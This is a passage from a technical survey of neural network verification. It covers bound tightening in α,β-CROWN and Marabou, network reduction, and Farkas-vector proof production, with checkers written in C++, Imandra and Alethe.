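Shmuel and Katz replaced only Marabou's first DeepPoly pass and kept DeepPoly for the rest of the search. With a limit of 14,100 seconds, this selective version solved 301 of 344 robustness queries, while ordinary Marabou solved 202. A third version, which computed joint bounds for nearly all groups of neurons, solved 94. On one network with multiplication and softmax layers, however, the third version solved all 36 queries and the selective version solved 29.

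As in the invented example, ordinary Marabou was faster on some easy queries, several dozen of them on most networks, so the running times appear to include the first pass. Shmuel and Katz also report a 17% lower average time, but each average covers only the queries that version solved, so the number solved is the better measure here. On a 14-layer network, ordinary Marabou solved 26 queries in an average of 16 seconds each, and the selective version solved 29 in an average of 1,321 seconds each. Some of that difference may come from the additional queries being hard.

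### Tightening again after every split

A verifier can also spread the extra work over the search by tightening bounds in each subproblem. Full bound propagation is usually too slow to run in every subproblem. Clip-and-Verify, which Zhou and colleagues added to α,β-CROWN in 2025, instead reuses linear bounds that the verifier already has.

Suppose a neuron has the input $x_1 + x_2 + 1$, with $x_1$ and $x_2$ in $[-1, 1]$. In the branch where the neuron is inactive, $x_1 + x_2 \le -1$. The first technique, relaxed clipping, shrinks the input range by applying the minimal-activity rule from Berthold's lecture to this inequality. Since $x_2$ is at least −1, $x_1$ is at most 0, and by the same reasoning $x_2$ is also at most 0. The verifier then evaluates its stored linear bounds on the smaller range.

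The second technique, complete clipping, directly tightens the bounds of selected neurons. For example, suppose another neuron has input $x_1 + x_2 + 0.5$. The inequality limits this input to at most −0.5, so the neuron is inactive. With only the shrunken range, the input could reach 0.5 and the neuron would look unstable.

In general, complete clipping minimises a linear function $a^T x + c$ over the input range, subject to $g^T x + h \le 0$. If the range has centre $\hat{x}$ and half-widths $\epsilon_j$, the minimum equals

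$$\max_{\beta \ge 0} \; (a + \beta g)^T \hat{x} - \sum_j |a_j + \beta g_j|\,\epsilon_j + c + \beta h$$

This replaces a problem in $n$ input variables with one in a single multiplier $\beta$. The function of $\beta$ is concave and piecewise linear, so the verifier can find its maximum by sorting the points where the slope changes, without a general solver. With several inequalities, the verifier adjusts one multiplier at a time. A GPU can do this for many neurons and subproblems in parallel.

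Zhou and colleagues compared the variants on three benchmarks: lsnc (stability of neural controllers), ACAS Xu and nn4sys (networks used in computer systems). "Relaxed" below includes a change in the order of splitting and clipping. The times are totals over the solved queries.

| Benchmark | No clipping | Relaxed | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc, subproblems | 142.3 million | 66.4 million | 5.3 million |
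| lsnc, time | 115 s | 98 s | 84 s |
| ACAS Xu, subproblems | 7.2 million | 2.6 million | 1.5 million |
| ACAS Xu, time | 281 s | 150 s | 169 s |
| nn4sys, subproblems | 4.4 million | 2.3 million | 2.1 million |
| nn4sys, time | 1,581 s | 1,166 s | 2,846 s |

The 96% reduction in subproblems was on lsnc, where the time fell by only 27% because each remaining subproblem took about 20 times as long. On nn4sys, complete clipping produced 7% fewer subproblems than relaxed clipping but took 2.4 times as long. These times include clipping, which happens during the search. The times without clipping are 2024 competition results, according to the paper, and may come from different hardware, so the comparison between the two clipping variants is more reliable. In the report by Kaulen and colleagues, the α,β-CROWN team mentions savings of over 50% in total running time on networks like those in lsnc,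 about twice the 27% in the table.

Complete clipping is most useful on very hard queries. For one property of a drone controller, α,β-CROWN without clipping did not finish in three days. It finished in 58 hours with relaxed clipping and in 22 hours with complete clipping.

### Removing stable neurons before verification

Stable neurons cause no splits, but a verifier may still have to process them in every subproblem. Marabou's Preprocessor merges or eliminates their variables. In *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction*, Zhong, Wang and Khoo (2023) instead save a smaller network as an ordinary network file, which other verifiers can read.

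The reduction deletes always-inactive neurons and combines always-active ones. If $k$ neurons in a layer are always active and the next layer has $n$ neurons, $n$ new neurons can replace the $k$ old ones. Each new neuron computes the total that one neuron in the next layer used to receive from the old ones. In the paper's example, three active neurons contribute $x_1 - x_2 + 1$ to one output and $3x_1 + x_2 + 7$ to another, so two new neurons are enough. The first expression can fall to −1, which a ReLU would turn into 0, so the reduction adds 1 before the ReLU and subtracts it afterwards.

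The procedure works from the last hidden layer back to the first. The output layer often has only about ten neurons, so $n$ starts small and tends to stay small. In exact arithmetic, the reduced network computes the same outputs as the original on the given input range. However, a proof about the reduced network covers the original only if the reduction contains no errors.

Across twelve image classifiers, the reduced networks were 10.6 times smaller on average. The largest went from 286,820 ReLUs to 7,207 in 3.5 seconds, and the smallest from 1,536 to 992 in 0.14 seconds. For the smallest network, the tighter α-CROWN bounds removed another 9% of the remaining neurons but took 22 times as long. On the largest, they ran out of memory. Zhong and colleagues therefore used plain CROWN bounds to test three verifiers:

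| Verifier | Mean speedup | Median speedup | Properties verified, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1.52 | 1.34 | 335 → 346 |
| VeriNet | 1.65 | 1.38 | 81 → 102 |
| PRIMA | 1.99 | 1.20 | 61 → 98 |

The medians and totals are calculated from the figures for each network. Two networks with speedups of about 5 account for much of PRIMA's high mean. PRIMA can benefit more from a smaller network because it uses DeepPoly, whose running time grows with the cube of the layer width. VeriNet verified 21 additional properties, mostly because preprocessing let it read two networks that it could not read in their original form. Those two networks account for 18 of the 21.

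α,β-CROWN's time fell from 101 to 90 seconds on the smallest network and from 14.3 to 5.7 seconds on the largest. The authors do not state whether these times include the reduction, but they give the time it takes as one reason for small speedups, which suggests that they do. If the 5.7 seconds left out the 3.5 seconds spent on reduction, the true speedup on the largest network would be 1.6 times instead of 2.5. The authors also left out violated properties, so the results apply only to queries where the property holds.

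### Reusing work across queries

For applications that make many similar queries about one network, a verifier can compute bounds once for a large input range and reuse them, because they also hold on every smaller range inside it. The disadvantage is that they are looser than bounds for the smaller range. If the one-off work costs $C$, and each query saves $s$ seconds of preprocessing but needs $e$ extra seconds of search, then reuse over $q$ queries pays off when

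$$q\,(s - e) > C$$

Tjeng and colleagues measured a case where computing bounds once for all possible images and reusing them for every query did not save time. The time spent on bounds fell from 3.44 to 1.49 seconds per query, but the main search rose from 0.08 to 56.47 seconds. Their total of 57.96 seconds leaves out the one-off computation, which took 3,593 seconds, or 0.36 seconds per query over 10,000 test images. Because the extra search time per query, $e$, is much larger than the time saved on bounds, $s$, reusing the bounds would take longer overall for any number of queries.

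Reuse works better when the new input range is close to the old one. *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification* (2023) merges neurons according to their output bounds. The reduced network approximates the original, but verifying it also verifies the original. This guarantee holds only on the input range for which the reduced network was built. Branch and bound can keep using the same reduced network because splitting the range produces smaller ranges inside it. The paper also reuses a reduced network for a drone controller once the drone approaches its target altitude, and the computed set of possible states becomes only slightly larger. The method builds the reduced network during verification, and the paper reports lower total computation time.

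A verifier can also reuse results about inner layers. Suppose it has proved that all values of the third layer within certain bounds lead to a safe output. To check the same property for a new image, it needs to bound only the first three layers. If the new bounds lie inside the old ones, the query is UNSAT. Sharing certificates this way saves time when the inner ranges of different queries overlap enough and the later layers are slow to analyze. Elsaleh and colleagues similarly carry over dead ends between queries in Marabou. A combination of phases that was impossible in one query remains impossible in the next if the new query only adds restrictions.

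When the network changes, old bounds may be wrong. If retraining alters only the last layers, the bounds that forward propagation gave for earlier layers remain valid. If it alters all the weights slightly, the verifier has to check everything again, but it can start from the leaves of the old search tree. A tree with 1,000 leaves has 999 inner nodes, so the verifier solves 1,000 subproblems instead of 1,999, as long as every leaf is still UNSAT. If a leaf is no longer UNSAT, the search has to continue from there. The old tree therefore helps only if most of its splits still suit the new network.

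## How a verifier builds a proof that no violation exists

When a verifier answers UNSAT, it has found a contradiction at every leaf of its search tree. If it saves the tree with a short reason for each contradiction, a second program, the proof checker, can confirm the answer without repeating the search. Verifiers are large programs tuned for speed, and proving one correct is usually infeasible. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) explains that proofs shift this burden to the checker, which can be much simpler.

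Marabou's proofs still have the basic form Isac and colleagues gave them in 2022, a tree with a list of multipliers at most of its leaves.

### Farkas vectors

At a leaf, the verifier has found that a linear program has no solution. To prove this, it provides one multiplier for each equation. Multiplying the equations by these numbers and adding them up gives a new equation that every solution would have to satisfy. If no values within the variable bounds satisfy the new equation, the linear program has no solution.

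The exact statement is a variant of Farkas' lemma, a classic result about linear inequalities. Take the constraints $A V = 0$ and $l \le V \le u$, with $m$ equations and $n$ variables. A list of multipliers $w$ combines the equations into

$$w^T A V = c_1 x_1 + c_2 x_2 + \dots + c_n x_n$$

The largest value that this sum can take within the bounds is

$$\sum_{c_i > 0} c_i\, u(x_i) + \sum_{c_i < 0} c_i\, l(x_i)$$

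The constraints have no solution exactly when some $w$ makes this largest value negative. Such a $w$ is a Farkas vector.

In a solution, every row of $AV$ equals zero, so every combination of the rows equals zero too. If some combination is always negative within the bounds, no solution can exist. The checker relies only on this direction of the lemma. The other direction guarantees that a suitable $w$ exists whenever there is no solution, so a verifier with exact arithmetic can always find one.

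The lemma requires zeros on the right-hand side, but a network's equations usually contain constants. The verifier removes each constant by adding to the equation a new variable whose lower and upper bounds both equal minus the constant.

To check a Farkas vector, a program multiplies the coefficients by the vector's entries and adds up the results for each variable. It then multiplies each sum by the variable's upper or lower bound, depending on the sum's sign, and tests whether the total is negative. None of this requires division, which makes rounding problems less likely. The result doesn't depend on how the verifier found the vector, because any vector that gives a negative total is a valid proof.

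### A proof tree for the small example

The running example asks whether $y$ can lie in $[0.25, 0.5]$ when $x_1$ lies in $[2, 3]$ and $x_2$ in $[-1, 1]$. Its three equations are:

1. $x_1 - x_2 - b_1 = 0$
2. $-2f_1 - b_2 = 0$
3. $f_2 - y = 0$

The tree below only illustrates the format, since bound propagation alone settles this query and Marabou would not need a tree for it. The tree follows the 2022 paper, which leaves out the auxiliary variables and instead adds an equation whenever a split makes a neuron active. The added equations are equation 4, $b_1 - f_1 = 0$, for the first neuron and equation 5, $b_2 - f_2 = 0$, for the second.

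The verifier first splits on the first neuron. The inactive half is already contradictory, so it becomes a leaf. In the active half, the verifier splits again, on the second neuron. This gives three leaves:

| Leaf | Bounds from the splits | Proof |
|---|---|---|
| First neuron inactive | $b_1 \le 0$, $f_1 = 0$ | $w = (-1, 0, 0)$ |
| First active, second inactive | $b_1 \ge 0$, $b_2 \le 0$, $f_2 = 0$ | the variable $f_2$ |
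| Both active | $b_1 \ge 0$, $b_2 \ge 0$ | $w = (-2, 1, 0, -2, 0)$ |

For the first leaf, the vector multiplies equation 1 by −1 and the other two by 0, which gives $-x_1 + x_2 + b_1 = 0$. Since $x_1$ is at least 2, $x_2$ is at most 1 and $b_1$ is at most 0, the left-hand side is at most $-2 + 1 + 0 = -1$ and cannot equal zero.

The second leaf needs no vector. The split sets $f_2$ to 0, but $y = f_2$ and the query requires $y \ge 0.25$. Isac and colleagues include $f_2 \ge 0.25$ among the starting bounds, so the proof only needs to identify $f_2$ as the variable with contradictory bounds.

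At the third leaf, the vector combines equations 1, 2 and 4:

$$-2(x_1 - x_2 - b_1) + (-2f_1 - b_2) - 2(b_1 - f_1) = -2x_1 + 2x_2 - b_2$$

The terms with $b_1$ and $f_1$ cancel. The remaining terms sum to at most $-4 + 2 - 0 = -2$, so this leaf is contradictory too. Every leaf is now closed, so the query is UNSAT.

The vectors in this tree have different lengths because the splits add equations. With Marabou's auxiliary variables, splits change only bounds, so all vectors have the same length. Equations 4 and 5 are then present from the start, as $f_1 - b_1 - a_1 = 0$ and $f_2 - b_2 - a_2 = 0$. The vector $(-2, 1, 0, 2, 0)$ closes the third leaf by producing $-2x_1 + 2x_2 - b_2 - 2a_1$, which is again at most −2.

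This second vector also shows that the tree is larger than necessary. Apart from the input ranges, it uses only $b_2 \ge 0$, which comes from the split on the second neuron, and $a_1 \ge 0$, which always holds, so it doesn't need the split on the first neuron. A verifier that split on the second neuron first would therefore need only two leaves. One query can have many valid proof trees, and their size depends on the choices the verifier made during its search.

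A verifier can use this during the search. PICID, by Isac and colleagues, looks up which splits contributed a bound to each contradiction, then adds a clause that rules out that combination of phases everywhere. It would derive from the vector $(-2, 1, 0, 2, 0)$ that the second neuron can never be active in this query, whatever the first neuron's phase.

The format also works for other piecewise-linear activation functions, where a split gives the node one child for each linear piece. The 2022 method does not cover smooth functions such as the sigmoid.

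### How the simplex algorithm yields the vectors

The verifier needs little extra work to get its Farkas vectors. At each step, the simplex algorithm already adds multiples of some equations to others, so every equation it holds is a combination of the original ones. The verifier only has to keep track of the multipliers.

At the third leaf, for example, the algorithm can arrive at $x_1 = 2$, $x_2 = 1$, $b_1 = f_1 = 1$ and $b_2 = f_2 = y = -2$. These values satisfy all five equations, but $b_2$ is below its lower bound of 0. Because one of the current equations is $b_2 = -2x_1 + 2x_2$, the algorithm could raise $b_2$ only by lowering $x_1$ or raising $x_2$, and both are already at their limits. It therefore stops and reports that there is no solution.

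The same equation implies the upper bound $b_2 \le -2$, which contradicts the lower bound of 0. Isac and colleagues prove that whenever simplex finds no solution, some variable has a lower bound above its upper bound, either from the start or because of a single current equation.

To recover the multipliers, the verifier can add a marker variable to each original equation: $t_1$ to the first, $t_2$ to the second and so on. Simplex treats the markers like any other variables. When it doubles an equation, it also doubles the marker, and when it adds two equations, it adds their markers. The equation that ends the run at the third leaf then reads

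$$-2x_1 + 2x_2 - b_2 - 2t_1 + t_2 - 2t_4 = 0$$

The coefficients of $t_1$ to $t_5$ form the Farkas vector (−2, 1, 0, −2, 0). The variables that replace the equations' constants can also serve as markers, so the method needs no extra columns for markers.

### One vector for each bound

Besides running simplex, a verifier tightens bounds, and a contradiction may depend on a long chain of earlier tightenings. A proof could record every tightening, but a single run can make many thousands of them, and most may have nothing to do with the final contradiction.

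For each variable $x$, Isac and colleagues instead store a vector $U(x)$ that justifies the current upper bound and a vector $L(x)$ that justifies the current lower bound. Each vector justifies its bound directly from the ground bounds, which are those in the query and those that splits have added. The vectors start as all zeros because ground bounds need no justification.

Suppose the verifier uses an equation $x_i = \sum_j c_j x_j$ to tighten the upper bound of $x_i$. The new bound, computed from the current bounds $u'$ and $l'$, is

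$$u'(x_i) = \sum_{c_j > 0} c_j\, u'(x_j) + \sum_{c_j < 0} c_j\, l'(x_j)$$

The verifier updates the vector in the same pattern:

$$U(x_i) = \sum_{c_j > 0} c_j\, U(x_j) + \sum_{c_j < 0} c_j\, L(x_j) + \mathrm{coef}$$

Here $\mathrm{coef}$ is the list of multipliers that produces the equation itself. The rule for lower bounds is the mirror image. At the leaf where both neurons are active, three tightenings are enough:

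| Equation used | New bound | Updated vector |
|---|---|---|
| $b_1 = x_1 - x_2$ | $b_1 \ge 1$ | $L(b_1) = (1, 0, 0, 0, 0)$ |
| $f_1 = b_1$ | $f_1 \ge 1$ | $L(f_1) = (1, 0, 0, 1, 0)$ |
| $b_2 = -2f_1$ | $b_2 \le -2$ | $U(b_2) = (-2, 1, 0, -2, 0)$ |

The verifier used the first bound to find the second, but the vector $L(f_1)$ no longer refers to that step. It represents the sum of equations 1 and 4, which is $x_1 - x_2 - f_1 = 0$, or $f_1 = x_1 - x_2$. That $f_1$ is at least 1 then follows from the input ranges alone. The third vector is −2 times the second, plus $(0, 1, 0, 0, 0)$ for equation 2.

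When a variable's upper bound falls below its lower bound, the Farkas vector for the contradiction is $U(x) - L(x)$. For $b_2$, the lower bound of 0 comes from the split, so $L(b_2)$ is the zero vector and the Farkas vector is $(-2, 1, 0, -2, 0)$. At the first leaf, the upper bound $b_1 \le 0$ comes from the split and the lower bound $b_1 \ge 1$ comes from equation 1, so the Farkas vector is $(0, 0, 0) - (1, 0, 0) = (-1, 0, 0)$. Both vectors appear in the tree.

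For a query with $n$ variables and $m$ equations, the verifier stores $2n$ vectors of $m$ numbers each. This takes $O(n \cdot m)$ memory no matter how many times it tightens a bound. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLU neurons, so with auxiliary variables its query has roughly 900 variables and 600 equations. The vectors hold about 1.1 million numbers, or 9 MB at eight bytes each. If the verifier kept a separate vector for each of 100,000 tightenings, it would store 60 million numbers.

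When a split adds bounds, they become ground bounds in that part of the tree, and the verifier resets their vectors to zero. All other vectors remain valid because splits only tighten bounds. In an example from the paper, a vector proves $y \le u(x) - l(z)$, so $y$ is at most 3 when $u(x) = 4$ and $l(z) = 1$. If a split later lowers $u(x)$ to 2, the same vector proves that $y$ is at most 1. When the search backtracks, the verifier restores the earlier ground bounds and removes the split's equations.

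### Lemmas for bounds that come from a ReLU

A Farkas vector can combine only linear equations, so it cannot justify bounds that depend on the nonlinear ReLU constraints. In the running example, the ReLU constraint and the bound $b_2 \le -2$ together imply that $f_2$ must be 0. The linear constraints only require $f_2 = b_2 + a_2$ with $a_2 \ge 0$, so they also allow $b_2 = -2$, $a_2 = 2.5$ and $f_2 = 0.5$.

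The verifier stores such a step as a lemma with four parts: the bound it started from, a Farkas vector that proves this bound, the rule it applied and the bound it derived. The rules come from a fixed list that the checker also has. For $f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b)$, the 2022 version has five:

| Known bound | Derived bound |
|---|---|
| $f \ge k$, with $k > 0$ | $b \ge k$ |
| $b \ge k$, with $k > 0$ | $f \ge k$ |
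| $f \le k$ | $b \le k$ |
| $b \le k$, with $k \le 0$ | $f \le 0$ |
| $b \le k$, with $k > 0$ | $f \le k$ |

Each rule follows from $f = \max(b, 0)$. For example, if $b$ and $f$ both have an upper bound of 7 and the verifier derives $f \le 5$, the third rule gives $b \le 5$.

The encoding determines which steps need a lemma. With the auxiliary variable, $b = f - a$ and $a \ge 0$, so a Farkas vector can prove $b \le 5$ without the third rule, but the verifier then needs a rule for the auxiliary variable. In PICID's worked example, a neuron's input is never negative, so the neuron is always active and a lemma sets the upper bound of its auxiliary variable to 0.

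Once the verifier has proved a lemma, it treats the derived bound as a ground bound at that node of the tree and everywhere below it. Later vectors can use the bound without repeating its proof. With lemmas, the running example has a proof that needs no split at all:

1. The vector $(1, 0, 0)$ proves $b_1 \ge 1$, and the second rule gives $f_1 \ge 1$.
2. The vector $(0, 1, 0)$ proves $b_2 \le -2$, using $f_1 \ge 1$ from the first lemma. The fourth rule gives $f_2 \le 0$.
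3. The vector $(0, 0, 1)$ produces $f_2 - y$, which is at most $0 - 0.25 = -0.25$.

The proof tree is now a single node with two lemmas and one Farkas vector. These record the bound propagation steps from preprocessing in a form that a checker can verify.

The lemmas in a proof need an order because one lemma can depend on another, and without an order two false lemmas could justify each other. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) numbers the lemmas in the order the verifier learned them and lets each depend only on lemmas with lower numbers. Its method uses these numbers to trace which lemmas a contradiction needs, then deletes the rest. Many lemmas are unnecessary because the verifier has to record each one before it can determine whether a later step will use it.

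### What the checker does

The checker receives the query and the proof, and goes through the tree from the root. Isac and colleagues describe these steps:

1. At the root, it confirms that the equations, bounds and ReLU constraints in the proof match the query.
2. At each new node, it adds the equations and bounds of that node to its current list.
3. At each split, it confirms that the children cover the linear cases of one activation constraint in the query.
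4. For each lemma, it confirms that the step follows one of the permitted rules.
5. At each leaf, it combines the equations with the Farkas vector and confirms that the largest possible value is negative, or that the named variable has contradictory bounds.

The checker visits the tree depth-first, finishing one branch before it starts the next. It never has to solve a linear program or choose where to split, so it needs no simplex code or search strategy.

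The checker must check the splits as well as the leaves. In the changed version of the running example, $y$ may lie in $[0, 0.5]$ and the correct answer is SAT. The leaf for the inactive first neuron is still contradictory, because its vector involves only $x_1$, $x_2$ and $b_1$. Suppose a faulty verifier omits the active half of the tree and reports UNSAT. Every leaf in its proof is correct, and the checker rejects the proof only because the split lacks a second child.

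A different bug might make the verifier attach the original tree, for $y$ in $[0.25, 0.5]$, to the changed query. That tree is complete and all its leaves are correct, but its root doesn't match the query. In Marabou, comparing the root with the query doesn't check the preprocessing, because the proof begins after preprocessing finishes.

### Why these proofs can be exponentially large

The evidence for a SAT answer is a single violating input, which is only five numbers for an ACAS Xu network, but a proof of UNSAT has to cover the whole input range.

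The proof's size comes from the splits, since the evidence for each leaf's linear program is short. That evidence is a solution if one exists and a Farkas vector if none does. A tree with $s$ two-way splits has $s + 1$ leaves, each with its own vector or bound contradiction, and a query with $k$ unstable neurons can need up to $2^k$ leaves. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that storing the whole proof may take a lot of memory even for small networks.

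A better format could shorten many proofs, but making all of them short faces a theoretical obstacle. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where every "yes" has evidence that a program can check in polynomial time. The class coNP is defined the same way for "no" answers. The verification problem is NP-complete, so if some format gave every UNSAT query a polynomial-size proof checkable in polynomial time, NP would equal coNP. Whether they are equal is a major open problem.

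This worst-case argument does not predict the size of any particular proof. The running example has valid proofs with one, two or three leaves. In practice, the size depends on how many splits the verifier needs, so tightening bounds can shorten the proof as well as speed up the search. However, each tighter bound needs its own justification, and lemmas also take up space. Isac and colleagues counted an average of about 302,000 vectors per proof on the ACAS Xu queries in their comparison, before removing unused lemmas.

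### The first evaluation

In 2022, Isac and colleagues added proof production to Marabou and tested it on 180 ACAS Xu queries, checking four properties on each of 45 networks. The verifier could not yet justify all of Marabou's methods for tightening bounds, so they switched off the unsupported ones. They left preprocessing on but did not produce proofs for it.

Marabou answered UNSAT on 113 of the queries. The proof trees for those queries had over 1.46 million leaves in total, or about 13,000 per query on average. The checker rejected 77 of the leaves.

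| | Total | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves | over 1.46 million | over 99.99% | 77 |
| Queries with an UNSAT answer | 113 | 97 (every leaf accepted) | 16 (at least one leaf rejected) |

The figure of over 99.99% that Wu and colleagues also give is a share of leaves. The share of complete proofs tells a user more, because a violation could lie in the part of the input range covered by a single unproved leaf. Without outside help, 86% of the proofs passed in full. Most of the other 16 had only a few rejected leaves, but one had many.

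The likely cause was rounding. Simplex rewrites its equations many times, and small errors build up in the multipliers. A slightly wrong vector can still be a valid proof if it leaves enough room. Suppose the fourth multiplier at the running example's third leaf came out as −1.9 instead of −2. The terms with $b_1$ and $f_1$ would no longer cancel, and the combination would be

$$-2x_1 + 2x_2 + 0.1\,b_1 - 0.1\,f_1 - b_2$$

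If $b_1$ has an upper bound of 4, the largest value is $-4 + 2 + 0.4 = -1.6$, and the checker accepts the vector. With a multiplier of −1.4, the largest value would be 0.4, and the checker would reject the vector even though the leaf is contradictory. Real errors are usually far smaller, but some contradictions hold only by a narrow margin.

A rejected leaf therefore does not mean that the UNSAT answer is wrong. To check the answers, Isac and colleagues passed each of the 77 leaves to cvc5, the successor of the general-purpose solver CVC4. Solvers of this kind are slow but typically avoid rounding errors. cvc5 confirmed that all 77 leaves were UNSAT, in less than 20 seconds each. Isac and colleagues concluded that all of Marabou's answers on the benchmark were correct, including those with faulty proofs.

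Leaves are much easier for such a solver than whole queries, because the splits above a leaf have already fixed the phases of some neurons. In preliminary tests for PICID, Isac and colleagues found that cvc5 could not solve any complete ACAS Xu query within two hours. The 2022 paper suggests using a fast verifier for the search and a slower but more exact solver for the few leaves where the verifier's arithmetic fails. If the slower solver can produce proofs, these can replace the faulty vectors in the tree. Otherwise, the user has to trust that solver for those leaves.

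The results cover only one family of networks with 300 ReLU neurons each. The authors suspected that the query with many rejected leaves was numerically unstable. In the 2025 experiments on the same benchmark, a single query again either failed the proof check or ran out of memory, which Isac and colleagues describe as consistent with the earlier result. Newer versions of Marabou test each vector before writing it to the proof. If a vector fails, Marabou marks that leaf for an external solver to settle.

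## Proof formats, checkers and what must still be trusted

The trusted base of a proof check is all the code, including the checker, and all the assumptions that must be correct for an accepted proof to establish its claim. A bug in the trusted base can make the checker accept a false proof, while a bug elsewhere can at worst lead to a rejected proof or no proof at all.

For a Marabou proof, the trusted base includes:

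- the checker's code, and the compiler and hardware that run it
- the arithmetic that the checker uses
- the mathematics behind the format, such as Farkas' lemma and the rules for ReLU lemmas
- the query that the checker reads, which has to describe the user's network and property

The simplex engine and the splitting strategy are outside it, because the checker tests their results.

### Marabou's own checker

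Isac and colleagues wrote their 2022 checker in C++. It uses floating-point arithmetic and came without a proof that its code is correct.

Rounding in the checker can make it accept an invalid proof, just as rounding in the verifier can spoil a valid one. Suppose $p - q - r = 0$, with $p \le 0.3$, $q \ge 0.1$ and $r \ge 0.2$. The values $p = 0.3$, $q = 0.1$ and $r = 0.2$ satisfy these constraints, but a faulty verifier might still report a contradiction and give the single multiplier 1 as its Farkas vector. The largest value of $p - q - r$ is exactly 0, so the vector doesn't prove a contradiction. But in ordinary double-precision arithmetic, $0.3 - 0.1 - 0.2$ comes out as about $-2.8 \times 10^{-17}$, so a checker that tests only whether the total is negative would accept the vector.

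A safety margin would prevent this but would also reject some valid vectors. Exact arithmetic prevents it only if the program also reads 0.3 as the fraction 3/10. The double-precision number nearest to 0.3 is slightly too small, and those nearest to 0.1 and 0.2 are slightly too large, so even exact arithmetic on these three numbers gives a negative total.

### A checker proved correct in Imandra

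*A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2025) presents a second checker for Marabou's proofs. Imandra is both a programming language and an interactive theorem prover, a tool in which people develop mathematical proofs and the computer checks every step. Users write programs in a subset of OCaml and prove theorems about the same code they run, so there is no separate model that could differ from the program. Imandra's real numbers have unlimited precision, so the checker does not round.

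The program goes through the proof tree much as the C++ checker does and works out the new bounds after each split itself. At a leaf, it combines the equations with the bounds. The bound $x_1 \ge 2$, for example, becomes the expression $x_1 - 2$, which no solution can make negative. For the leaf of the running example where the first neuron is inactive, the Farkas vector $(-1, 0, 0)$ leads to

$$-(x_1 - x_2 - b_1) + (x_1 - 2) + (1 - x_2) + (0 - b_1) = -1$$

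All the variables cancel and the sum is always −1, whereas a solution would make it at least 0.

The main theorem states that if the checker accepts a tree, no assignment satisfies the query at its root. The proof has three parts:

1. An accepted leaf has no solution. This follows from Farkas' lemma, in the one direction that checking needs. The authors' proof of that direction takes nearly 200 lines, including auxiliary lemmas.
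2. Every solution at a node is also a solution of one of its halves. For a ReLU split, either $b$ is negative and $f$ is 0, or $b$ is at least 0 and $a$ is 0.
3. If neither half has a solution, the node has none. By induction, this carries over from the leaves to the root.

The theorem covers only soundness, so the checker could in principle reject a valid proof, which would waste time but not give false assurance.

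The theorem also assumes that the query and tree are already in memory. Users still have to trust the code that reads Marabou's output, any processing of the query before the proof began, and Imandra itself. Desmartin and colleagues plan to address part of this by connecting the checker to Vehicle, a language for stating properties of networks. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) still lists importing solver proofs through Vehicle as future work.

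Desmartin and colleagues tested the checker on two sets of queries. The times are averages per query:

| | Vehicle collision avoidance | Robot navigation |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU neurons | 137 | 32 |
| Proofs checked | 276 | 180 |
| Marabou's solving time | 5.40 s | 5.62 s |
| C++ checker | 0.003 s | 0.03 s |
| Imandra checker | 24.64 s | 26.72 s |

Both checkers accepted all 456 proofs. The reported slowdown, a factor of 4.56 to 4.76, is roughly Imandra's checking time divided by the solving time, so solving and then checking takes 5.6 to 5.8 times as long as solving alone. Imandra is about 900 times slower than the C++ checker on the robot queries and several thousand times slower on the others. The reported causes are exact arithmetic and plain lists, which store every zero in a vector. Proofs of 5 MB or more were excluded, which removed 17 collision queries and 33 robot queries, so the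 averages cover only the smaller proofs.

The checker's main gap is its support for the lemmas that derive bounds from ReLUs. Its developers programmed this part in Imandra but have not yet proved it sound, and they switched the lemmas off in Marabou for the tests. Lemmas can replace splits, as in the running example, so leaving one out of a large query can add a whole subtree to the proof. The developers call lemmas key to scaling.

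### Picid: Marabou proofs in a standard format

For PICID (also written Picid), Isac and colleagues chose Alethe, a proof format for which other people had already built checkers. Alethe is a standard format for general-purpose logic solvers such as cvc5. An Alethe proof is a list of steps. Each step contains a clause (a list of statements, at least one of which must be true) and names the rule that justifies it. The proof ends with an empty clause, which cannot be true, so the assumptions at the start must contradict each other.

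Picid first preprocesses the query with Marabou's modules, then divides the search between CaDiCaL and Marabou. CaDiCaL is a SAT solver, a program for problems whose variables are either true or false. It uses one variable per ReLU to choose that ReLU's phase. Marabou turns each choice into bounds and looks for a linear contradiction. If it finds one, it sends CaDiCaL a clause that rules out the combination of phases responsible. Marabou can also report to CaDiCaL when the current bounds force another neuron's phase. The two programs communicate through a standard interface, IPASIR-UP, so developers could replace CaDiCaL with another SAT solver.

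This design uses CaDiCaL's record of how its clauses together rule out every combination of phases, rather than a proof tree. Picid translates that record into Alethe, and Marabou has to justify only the clauses it contributed.

#### From a Farkas vector to an Alethe step

Marabou's Farkas vector contains multipliers for equations only, while Alethe's rule for linear arithmetic, `la_generic`, also needs one for each bound. Picid gets the bound multipliers from the coefficients in the combined equation. For a variable with coefficient $c$, it adds the upper bound with multiplier $c$ if $c$ is positive, or the lower bound with multiplier $-c$ if $c$ is negative. The variables then cancel as they do in the Imandra checker.

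In the running example, the vector $(-2, 1, 0, 2, 0)$ combines the equations into $-2x_1 + 2x_2 - b_2 - 2a_1$. The resulting step contains seven statements:

| Statement in the clause | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| not $x_1 - x_2 - b_1 = 0$ | −2 |
| not $-2f_1 - b_2 = 0$ | 1 |
| not $f_1 - b_1 - a_1 = 0$ | 2 |
| not $x_1 \ge 2$ | 2 |
| not $x_2 \le 1$ | 2 |
| not $b_2 \ge 0$ | 1 |
| not $a_1 \ge 0$ | 2 |

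A program checks the step by removing each "not", multiplying and adding. The terms cancel to leave −2 ≥ 0, which is false, so the seven equations and bounds cannot all hold and the clause is true. Six of them come from the query, so later steps can remove them, leaving "not $b_2 \ge 0$", which means that the second neuron cannot be active. A similar step uses $y \ge 0.25$ to rule out the inactive case, and the two results together give the empty clause.

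Picid does this conversion with an arbitrary-precision library, although the rest of its Marabou part uses floating-point numbers.

#### ReLU assumptions and holes

A ReLU lemma becomes a short chain of logical steps. The proof assumes that each ReLU has an active phase, with $b \ge 0$ and $a \le 0$, and an inactive phase, with $b \le 0$ and $f \le 0$. In the paper's example, the known bound $b \ge 1$ rules out the inactive phase, so $a \le 0$.

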